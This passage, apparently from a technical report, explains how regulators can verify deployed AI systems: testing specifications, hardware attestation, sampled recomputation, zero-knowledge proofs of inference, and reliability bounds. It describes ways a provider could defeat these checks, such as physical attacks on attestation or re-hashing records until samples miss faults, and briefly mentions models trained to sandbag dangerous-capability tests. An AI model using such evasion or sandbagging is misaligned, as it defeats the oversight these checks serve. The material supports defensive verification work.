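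Ospanov and colleagues then measured how often two AI models could solve a problem together, with one translating it from English and the other proving the result. A problem counted as solved only if the proof matched the original English. The best success rate was about 36 percent, although researchers had reported 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof as separate tasks. Those rates would give about 67 percent if the two steps failed independently. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the problems, the success rate rose to 70 percent, so a good part of the shortfall came from faulty statements rather than weak provers.

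The figures for software are no better. Ye and colleagues built Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, and asked AI models to write a specification for each. The best model wrote one that was neither too weak nor too strong for only about half the tasks. If a specification is too strong, a correct program fails to meet it and somebody investigates, but if it is too weak, a faulty program can pass. The rate of misleading guarantees must therefore be lower than the overall error rate of about 50 percent, unless every incorrect specification was too weak.

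All these results come from 2025 models, and later models are much better at writing Lean, so the results are not error rates for current systems. Competition problems and short programs are also easier to specify than an aircraft or a chatbot. The Navier–Stokes case shows that mismatches still occurred in 2026, though it gives no rate.

### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because their wishes aren't formal objects. But engineers can test a specification much as they test a program.

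The simplest test is to collect outcomes that everyone agrees are good or bad, and check that the specification permits the good ones and forbids the bad ones. Past accidents and near misses can supply examples. For the aircraft networks, the collisions that Bak and Tran found would have exposed a flaw in the head-on property, which permits them. For lean-zip, a tester could submit two functions that return their input unchanged. The round-trip theorem holds for them even though they don't compress anything, so anyone who wants compression needs another theorem. This kind of test catches only failures that somebody thinks of.

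Mutation automatically finds some of the other gaps in a specification. A tool makes small changes to the program and reruns the verifier after each one. Suppose a verified car brakes fully when the vehicle ahead is too close, and the tool changes the program so that it brakes at half strength. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require full braking. Some changes are harmless, so a person has to review each change that passes.

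The tool can also change the specification. If the verifier can prove that the design meets a stricter version, the original was weaker than it needed to be, and the engineer can adopt the stricter one without changing the design. In 2024, Goldweber and colleagues combined automatic checks, tests and mutation in IronSpec, a tool for evaluating specifications.

To rule out a vacuous guarantee, the engineer has to show that all the premises can hold at once, and one example is enough. For the correct version of the head-on property, a distance of 1,600 feet meets the condition on distance, and a complete example adds values for the speeds and angles. With the mistaken upper limit of 549, a solver would report that no example exists. In a proof assistant, she can state the existence of an example as a separate theorem and have the kernel check it. She should also check whether the solver's example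 is realistic, because the guarantee is worthless in practice if no aircraft could be in a situation that meets the premises.

Two people or teams can also write the specification separately and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the attempt may turn up a situation that one version permits and the other forbids, and someone can decide which is right. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, uses a similar check, counting an AI's specification as correct only if it is proved equivalent to a hidden one. As with proof checkers, the value of a second version depends on how independent it is. Two copies of the same AI model may misread an instruction in the same way, and two teams working from the same incomplete document will probably both leave out whatever it omits.

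Developers sometimes translate the formal version back into English and compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back can also be unfaithful. An AI that knows what the text is supposed to mean may "correct" the mismatch when translating back, as ChatGPT corrected the wrong factorisation. The comparison is more informative if the translator hasn't seen the original text. Even then, a match is only evidence that the two versions agree.

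None of these tests can show that a world model is true. For that, engineers need measurements before deployment and, once the system is running, the monitors described earlier. A distributed system can count repeated messages, and a car can compare how fast it slows down with its model's prediction. Monitoring works when the system can observe whether an assumption holds and has time to respond if it doesn't. With synthetic DNA, a sensor could detect that the machine has made the wrong sequence, but evidence that an approved sequence is harmful might appear only after somebody has used it.

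## Hardware attestation: showing which system is running

A regulator who has checked the specification and the proof still has to find out which system the company runs. If she sends the system a question, the answer doesn't show what produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that would save a provider money and are hard to notice in the text, such as using a smaller model at busy times, using less precise weights, skipping layers, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. An intruder could also replace the model without the provider's knowledge.

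With hardware attestation, the chip signs the statement that names the model. If the company signed it instead, the regulator would have to trust the party she is checking.

### From a key in the chip to a released secret

Attestation relies on hashes, the short digital fingerprints of files. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. A typical check has six steps:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. Software can ask the chip to sign a report but can't read the secret key.
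2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it. The firmware hashes the boot program, which hashes the operating system, and so on. The chip combines each new hash with the previous total and hashes the pair, so a later component can't erase the record of an earlier one.
3. **Challenge.** The regulator sends a random number that she has never used before. Without it, the company could answer with a copy of last year's report.
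4. **Report.** The chip signs the measurements together with the random number. The report usually also contains a public key that the measured software has just created, and the regulator uses this key to encrypt her connection. Otherwise the company could forward her challenge to an approved machine and answer her questions from another.
5. **Comparison.** The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurements against a list of expected values.
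6. **Release.** If everything matches, a key server sends the machine a secret, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights. A machine with the wrong software never gets the key, so it can't run the model at all.

In *EnclaveX* (2026), a separate service does the last two steps. It stores a policy of permitted measurements and hands out decryption keys only after a successful check. A machine with an AI accelerator needs two reports, one for the main processor's protected environment and one for the accelerator.

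A hash mismatch is inconclusive, because a harmless update changes the hash just as a malicious one does. A false acceptance occurs when a machine produces a valid report but is running something other than what the report describes.

### Tying the proof to the running weights

The measurements taken at startup normally cover programs, while a model's weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes and load later. The program that loads them therefore has to check them. Let h be the hash of the weight file that the verifier analysed. Three facts then connect the proof to the machine:

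- The certificate proves the safety property for the weights with hash h.
- The loading program contains the value h and rejects any file with a different hash.
- The chip's report contains the hash of the loading program, including h.

If the report is valid, the machine runs this loader, so the weights in use have hash h and the theorem applies to them. The guarantee now also assumes that the chip's key is still secret, that the loader works correctly, and that nobody has found a second file with hash h. An ordinary programming mistake is most likely to break the second of these assumptions. For example, a loader that hashes the file and then reads it from disk again may load weights it never checked.

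The same weights can give different outputs when run with a different library or number format, as described in the section on deployed networks, so the expected values also have to cover the inference software and its settings.

The attestation report describes the software that the machine loaded at launch. If an intruder later exploits a bug, the original measurements still match. *EnclaveX* narrows this gap with an operating system module that also measures applications at runtime.

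### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies a system but provides no evidence that the system behaves well. An aircraft could attest that it carries exactly the 45 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues analysed, and those networks would still steer it into the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Assurance about behaviour has to come from the proof, the tests and the specification.

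Somebody also has to decide which hashes to accept. A regulator who gets a list of approved hashes from the company learns only that the company runs what it intended to run. She also needs the source code and a way to compile it that gives the same hash every time.

An attestation report covers one machine, but a large AI service uses thousands. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a trusted output from a single chip may not give auditors enough information about a cluster of that size. If a company attests 100 of its 10,000 machines, the regulator knows nothing about the other 9,900 unless she can also trace which machines handle public requests.

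### Confidential computing on AI chips

AI accelerators already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators and an Intel processor. The system encrypts the processor's memory, the commands and data sent between the processor and the accelerators, and the traffic among the accelerators. As recently as April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing did not support workloads on several accelerators.

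Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed inference by about 1.5 percent on four accelerators and 3 percent on eight when the model was well configured, and by 30 to 40 percent when the software settings were unsuitable. It slowed training on eight accelerators by 10 to 13 percent.

Protection slows communication with the accelerator, but the calculations run at full speed. Each command to the accelerator takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one experiment, a step of a model required 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4 percent longer.

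Given these figures, overhead is a weak objection to attestation during inference. The figures come from employees of a company called Confidential.ai, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports overhead of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection resists an attacker.

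### When the owner of the machine is the one being checked

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machine defeated the attestation of widely used Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attack affected the newest protections from both companies. It also affected the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators, which depends on the processor's protected environment. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers produced an attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. This was a false acceptance by the part of the system meant to identify the rest.

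The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel (2025) replied that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and had no plans for a fix. The article also reported no evidence that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory.

This position is defensible for the customers these products were designed for. A bank that rents a server mainly fears other tenants, remote intruders and perhaps a dishonest employee of the cloud company. The company guards the building and would lose business if someone tampered with its machines.

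When a regulator checks an AI developer, or one government checks another, however, the machine's owner has unlimited physical access, plenty of time and possibly a motive to cheat. The main threat is then a physical attack by the owner, which manufacturers exclude from what their chips protect against. A valid report is still good evidence against mistakes, such as an engineer deploying last month's weights, and against remote intruders. But if an owner who wants to cheat can always produce a valid report, the report is no evidence against cheating. The regulator would have to add physical protection, such as housing the machines in a third party's building, or use a check that does not depend on the chip.

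### Hardware with a built-in inspector

Petrie and colleagues propose chips designed for this harder case. They call the idea flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in a report commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions that pass between them. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

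Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine has loaded, while a guarantee processor could also attest to what the chip has done with it. For example, a group of devices could jointly certify that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. The devices could also enforce rules, such as letting a model run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place, or disabling a chip if its owner skips a quarterly security update. The chip's owner or several governments acting together could set these rules.

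The reports and encrypted links described above are already commercially available. The guarantee processor and its enclosure are still a design, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both new chips and additions to existing ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. The full design has to resist a determined state, which is a much higher standard than current processors meet.

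Even a perfect enclosure would not establish how a model behaves. A device could certify that a model passed a safety test, but a developer might have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

A checker who has the weights can run the model again on the prompt and the answer, and compare each token with what the model would have chosen. This takes less computing than producing the original answer. A language model generates text one token at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass, typically at 3 to 10 times the speed, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

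Rounding can make two honest runs differ slightly, so the checker needs a way to tell these differences from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has both sides use the same random seed when they pick tokens, which leaves the provider very little room to deviate and requires no extra work from it. *EigenAI* (2026) instead removes the numerical variation, so any difference between two runs is evidence of a fault. In *TOPLOC*, the provider stores 258 bytes of compressed internal values for every 32 tokens. The method made no errors in the paper's own tests, which covered altered models, prompts and number formats.

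Nobody has to recheck everything. Suppose the regulator rechecks a randomly chosen fraction s of all outputs, and the company has altered k of them. Each altered output escapes the sample with probability 1 − s. All k escape with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ

If she rechecks 1 percent and the company has altered 300 outputs, the chance that she catches none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The following table shows how the chance of complete escape depends on both numbers:

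| Share rechecked | 1 altered output | 10 altered | 100 altered | 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

Sampling is therefore very good at detecting a company that routinely serves a cheaper model. If a recheck needs a fifth of the original computing, checking 1 percent of outputs adds only 0.2 percent to the total computing. But sampling is a poor defence against a single altered output. The regulator would have to recheck 95 percent of all outputs to have a 95 percent chance of catching it, and by then the harmful answer may already have reached someone.

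The formula assumes that a recheck always detects an altered output. If it detects one only half the time, the effective sampling rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, and the chance that all 300 altered outputs go undetected rises from 4.9 to 22 percent.

The company must also finalize its records before it learns which ones the regulator will pick. The records must be complete, because the regulator can't sample an output that was never recorded. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses this with devices that record network traffic, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report. Rechecking would take place on machines with no outside connection, because the checker needs the model's weights and users' prompts, which companies rarely want to share.

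### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove that a particular model produced a particular output, and the checker needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware to verify the proof. These proofs work because checking a large calculation can take much less effort than doing it.

Suppose one layer of a network computes y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = 3x₂. A client secretly picks two random numbers, 3 and 7, and works out in advance that

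3y₁ + 7y₂ = 6x₁ + 24x₂

For the input (4, 5), the right-hand side is 144. The correct output, (13, 15), also gives 3 × 13 + 7 × 15 = 144 on the left-hand side. If the server returns (13, 16), the left-hand side is 151, which shows the answer is wrong. Computing a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 17 million multiplications, while this check takes about 8,000. If the client picks the multipliers at random and calculates modulo a prime near 2³¹, a wrong answer has about a one in two billion chance of passing.

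The random numbers have to stay secret until the server has answered. A server that knew the 3 and the 7 could return (20, 12), a wrong answer that also gives 144. *Maverick* (2026) has the client store precomputed values for this kind of check. For a model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes and the server does no extra work. But the check convinces only the client who holds the secret numbers.

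To convince everyone else, the provider publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes its weights and all intermediate results without revealing them. It then derives the random numbers from that hash, so it can't adjust the results to suit the numbers. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random masking, so the checker learns that the claim is true but nothing about the weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, does this for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de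 IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, published proofs for models with about 30 billion parameters and much longer texts. Solberg compares the systems, including zkLLM from 2024:

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | yes |
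| FlashProve | 400 billion, 16 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | no |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | no |

The GPUs differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. According to *Maverick*, FlashProve is also slower when it handles one request at a time, taking 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. By default, its proof covers only one token of the reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens, but about 19,000 such proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

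Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg's proofs for the 32.5-billion-parameter model take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text with the matching software, and about 90 times as long as computing it with a faster standard setup. A 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents to prove.

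The proofs also require the provider to run a different version of the model, because both systems replace rounded arithmetic with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. Solberg's version picks a different next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions and scores 81.8 instead of 83.2 percent on a general knowledge test. Using whole numbers does help verification by avoiding the rounding differences described earlier. A developer could prove a safety property of the whole-number network and then prove that this exact network produced the output, so the safety proof would apply to the deployed network.

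The software that makes and checks these proofs is part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic's team proved the FlashProve protocol sound in Lean, but those proofs don't cover the fast checker meant for everyday use. Flaws in such software can make an invalid proof look valid. Google had published a zero-knowledge proof about an efficient quantum circuit, and in April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits exploited flaws in Google's code to produce an apparently valid proof of an even better circuit, without having made any scientific advance (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google has since repaired the code, and its own scientific claim was unaffected.

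### Proving only part of the calculation

Sampling can also make proofs faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few for the checker to test. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The check is weaker than a full proof because a small change can lie outside the revealed values.

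Song applies the idea to ordinary rounded arithmetic, which would let providers keep their existing software. The default settings detect cheating only if at least half of the computation in some part of a response is wrong. The scheme uses 105 samples in each of three groups, rather than a few dozen, because a hash of the provider's own records determines the sample. A cheating provider can therefore change the records slightly and try again until the sample misses every fault. If half the work is wrong, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even after 2⁶⁴ attempts the provider's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹. To detect cheating on a tenth of the work, the scheme needs 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times the computing. Song has published the design as a preprint and has tested its full zero-knowledge proofs mainly on small models.

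The main options differ more in what they can miss than in how they work:

| Method | Extra computing | Chance of catching one altered output | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | about 1 to 3% | high, unless someone has tampered with the hardware | the manufacturer and physical security |
| Recomputing 1% of outputs | under 1% | 1% | complete records and access to the weights |
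| Proof of every output | about 40 to 95 times the original | practically certain | the cryptography and the checking program |

A regulator could demand a full zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of outputs. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the output itself, proving one output in a thousand adds 5 percent to the provider's computation. The regulator never needs to see the weights. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in its design, to use if they mature.

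### Proofs about training

The same methods could in principle show how a model was trained, for example that its developer used only declared data or stayed below a legal limit on computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that rules based on the amount of training computation rely on self-reporting, because no technical method exists to verify that amount.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Answering a challenge of 512 tokens takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, depending on the model's size. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters. Large models train on trillions of tokens. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, covering one trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. These proofs can therefore cover only a sample of a training run, and a sample can easily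 miss a small set of forbidden documents.

Attestation adds much less overhead here as well. A measured training program could hash every file it reads and have the chip sign those hashes together with the hash of the finished weights. Based on Asad and Grunseid's measurements, the protected environment would slow training by 10 to 13 percent on eight accelerators. A regulator could then check that the hash of the finished weights matches the h in the safety proof, although a developer who owns the machines could defeat this check in the same way as any other attestation.

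## Estimating the chance that a verified claim is false

How strongly a verifier's "yes" supports a claim depends on α, the rate at which the verifier accepts false claims, which is usually unknown. An engineer can test the verifier to bound α, or argue that the verifier has no fault that would let a false claim through. Both methods also work for the verified system itself. They give usable numbers only for inputs like those the engineer considered, and an AI that searches for proofs may submit very different inputs.

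### What failure-free tests can show

If a system fails each trial independently with probability q, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This is about 5 percent when q = 3/n. An engineer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A bound of one in a thousand takes three thousand trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion.

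To bound α, she needs to run the verifier on claims she knows are false and count how many it accepts. The verifier PyRAT accepted none of the 186 false claims it was tested on in SoundnessBench, which gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent. In the earlier example, where 90 percent of claims are true and the verifier accepts 80 percent of those, up to 22 in 10,000 accepted claims could then be false. These figures are optimistic because the 186 claims concern at most 26 networks. A bug often affects one kind of layer, so errors on claims about the same network tend to occur together. If the claims were equivalent to just 26 independent trials, the upper bound would rise to about 11 percent.

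In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what such bounds mean for testing aircraft software. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten this enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the bug record of one experimental program and estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

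The amount of testing needed depends on the number of trials, not the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second needs only 16 days of testing. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time for testers to skip. Many AI systems are in between, because a developer can run copies in parallel. At a tenth of a second each, three billion trials take about three and a half days on a thousand machines.

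Knowing whether three billion answers are right is harder. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives three conditions for a sound test: the method of judging the answers is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software in use. If the judging program is built on the same misconception as the system, it will pass the resulting mistakes however many times the test is run. The trials must also resemble real use, because three billion flights in calm weather give little evidence of how the system will perform in a storm.

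Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by treating probability as degree of belief. Take an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure. She should expect it to survive a further time t with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, an observer must either watch it run for a billion hours without a failure or start with strong reasons to trust it, which a proof could provide.

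### The chance that there is no fault at all

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could usefully quantify confidence in a proof. One can assign a probability that the proof is wrong, but if it is wrong, the system's true failure rate might be tiny or enormous. Later work avoids part of this difficulty by using the probability of perfection, which is the degree of belief that the system has no fault of the relevant kind.

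Let p be that probability, and suppose that a faulty system fails each demand (each occasion on which it has to act) with probability q. The chance that the system survives n demands is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't change, so the result never falls below p, whatever q is. The following table compares two systems that each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on their first demand. The first system is perfect with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails once in 1,000 demands. The second certainly has a fault and fails once in 10,000 demands.

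| Demands | Survival if perfect with probability 0.9 | Survival if certainly faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |

A short test can't tell these systems apart, but they differ enormously over a long life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that this explains how aircraft certification works. The standard for aircraft software sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for less critical ones. Most concern documents and code, such as whether each requirement has matching code, and don't measure a failure rate. But meeting the extra objectives can make an assessor more confident that no fault remains.

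Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the word "perfection" rather than "correctness" because a program can be correct with respect to a bad specification and still have a critical failure, which a perfect program never has. For a verified system, the probability of perfection, p, therefore has to account for everything the claim depends on. If the engineer puts the chance of a wrong proof at 0.1 percent and the chance that the specification misses a critical failure at 5 percent, p can be as low as 94.9 percent, even if nothing else can go wrong. A better proof checker could raise p by at most 0.1 percentage points.

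The value of p is the weakest part of the method. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of a flaw those checks should have caught. An engineer could also use the record of past projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give a 92 percent chance, and 98 give 99 percent. Few verification methods have 98 comparable projects behind them, and confirming each success takes decades because "success" means that no critical failure ever occurs.

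### Assuming the worst about everything else

With p = 0.9, a floor of 90 percent allows up to a one in ten chance of failure, which is far too high for an aircraft. Good experience in service should raise the floor. But using that experience in Bayes' rule requires a full prior, including how likely each value of q is if the system has a fault, and nobody can justify one in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she is willing to, here p, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the most pessimistic prediction.

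That prior puts all the remaining belief on a single value of q. The worst value isn't a large one, because a system that fails often would probably have failed already. Nor is it a tiny one, because such a system would rarely fail later. Suppose the system has handled r demands without failure and now faces another r. The worst q is about 0.72/r, which gives a faulty system a 49 percent chance of having come through so far and a 24 percent chance of surviving both periods. The guaranteed chance of surviving the second period is then

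(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) = 97.4%

Here is the same calculation for other periods, next to the figure for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion:

| Further demands | Guaranteed survival if p = 0.9 | Survival with no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of those seen | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| As many as seen | 97.4% | 50% |
| 10 times as many | 92.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 times as many | 90.5% | 1.0% |

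Flight tests may cover a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by 2014. No test programme can support a prediction that far ahead. Rushby and colleagues point out that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the larger number of failure-free flights (r) supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

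This way of building up confidence suits aircraft, whose software changes slowly, better than it suits AI models. A retrained network is a new system, so its count of failure-free demands restarts at zero and assessors need a new argument for p.

The inference is also conservative only about q, and pessimism about the faulty case does not correct an inflated belief that there is no fault. If the engineer puts the probability of no fault at 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5, the calculated guarantee is a 97.4 percent chance of surviving an equal period, when it should be 83 percent.

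### A tested system with a possibly perfect backup

Designers can also benefit from a possibly perfect component when the main system is too complicated to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby's example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that one might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

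Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B has any fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B has a fault. If we assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does, the probability of system failure is the probability that A fails on this demand and B has a fault. Once pA and pB are given, these two events are independent, because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Their probabilities can therefore be multiplied. If pA is one in a thousand and pB is one in a hundred, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most one in 100,000.

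But an assessor doesn't know pA and pB, and her beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor, in which case pA is 0.01 and pB is 0.1. Otherwise they are 0.0001 and 0.001. Her averages are about 0.0011 and 0.011, and their product is 1.2 in 100,000. If she instead multiplies within each case and then averages, she gets 10 in 100,000, about eight times as much. The product of the averages is lower because it doesn't account for the misunderstanding making both channels worse at once.

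Littlewood and Rushby handle the problem by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels defeats them together. If C absorbs all the dependence in the assessor's beliefs, the bound becomes

C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are her average beliefs. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which together with the figures above gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If she could improve PA and PB to one in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, then, more proof and more testing of the separate channels achieve nothing.

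A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 illustrates C. Two of the aircraft's four engines lost power over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers to manage the fuel and used whichever one its checks rated healthier. The selected computer was generating the right commands for the pumps but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The device was independent, but the rule for using its alarm relied on the same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer.

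A different rule, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids choosing C. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent sure of the same for pB, can be 85 percent sure that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. She gets this by multiplying the two bounds and adding her doubts of 5 and 10 percent. But by the rule given earlier for combining a failure rate with the doubt about it, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 15 percent if she knows nothing about what happens when a claim is wrong.

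For an AI system, A could be a neural network that has passed many tests and B a small verified controller that can bring the system to a safe state on its own. A second channel also adds unnecessary interventions, such as shutting down a reactor, which is expensive, or braking a car hard, which can cause a crash. Engineers therefore need to prove that B doesn't intervene needlessly, as well as that it acts when it must. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" B, which may have a fault but hardly ever fails.

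### Programs that fail together

An engineer can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, neither of which can be assumed perfect, to get the chance that both fail. The classic evidence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), for which Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

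Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of those too. If that pair had failed independently, they would have been expected to share less than one failure.

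The students had not copied from each other. About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. Knight and Leveson warn that their result is for one small program and may not extend to others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent such joint failures.

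Programs can even fail together without sharing any fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each then fails once in a thousand inputs. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million inputs. But on a hard input both fail with probability 1 in 100, so the true rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The second program is still worth having, but it reduces failures tenfold rather than the thousandfold that multiplying predicts.

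Testing can't show whether two very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

Cost used to be the main practical objection to writing several versions of a program, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have led people to try the idea again. Making versions cheaper doesn't stop them from failing on the same inputs, which is the problem Knight and Leveson found in programs written by 27 students. The problem may be worse for programs from one model, because they all come from the same weights, while the students had different teachers and habits. The same caution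 applies to proof checkers that an AI writes.

### When an AI searches for a proof

All these estimates assume that demands arrive more or less by chance. An AI that looks for a proof makes many attempts, and a false claim needs only one of them to slip through. If each wrong attempt independently has a chance α of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

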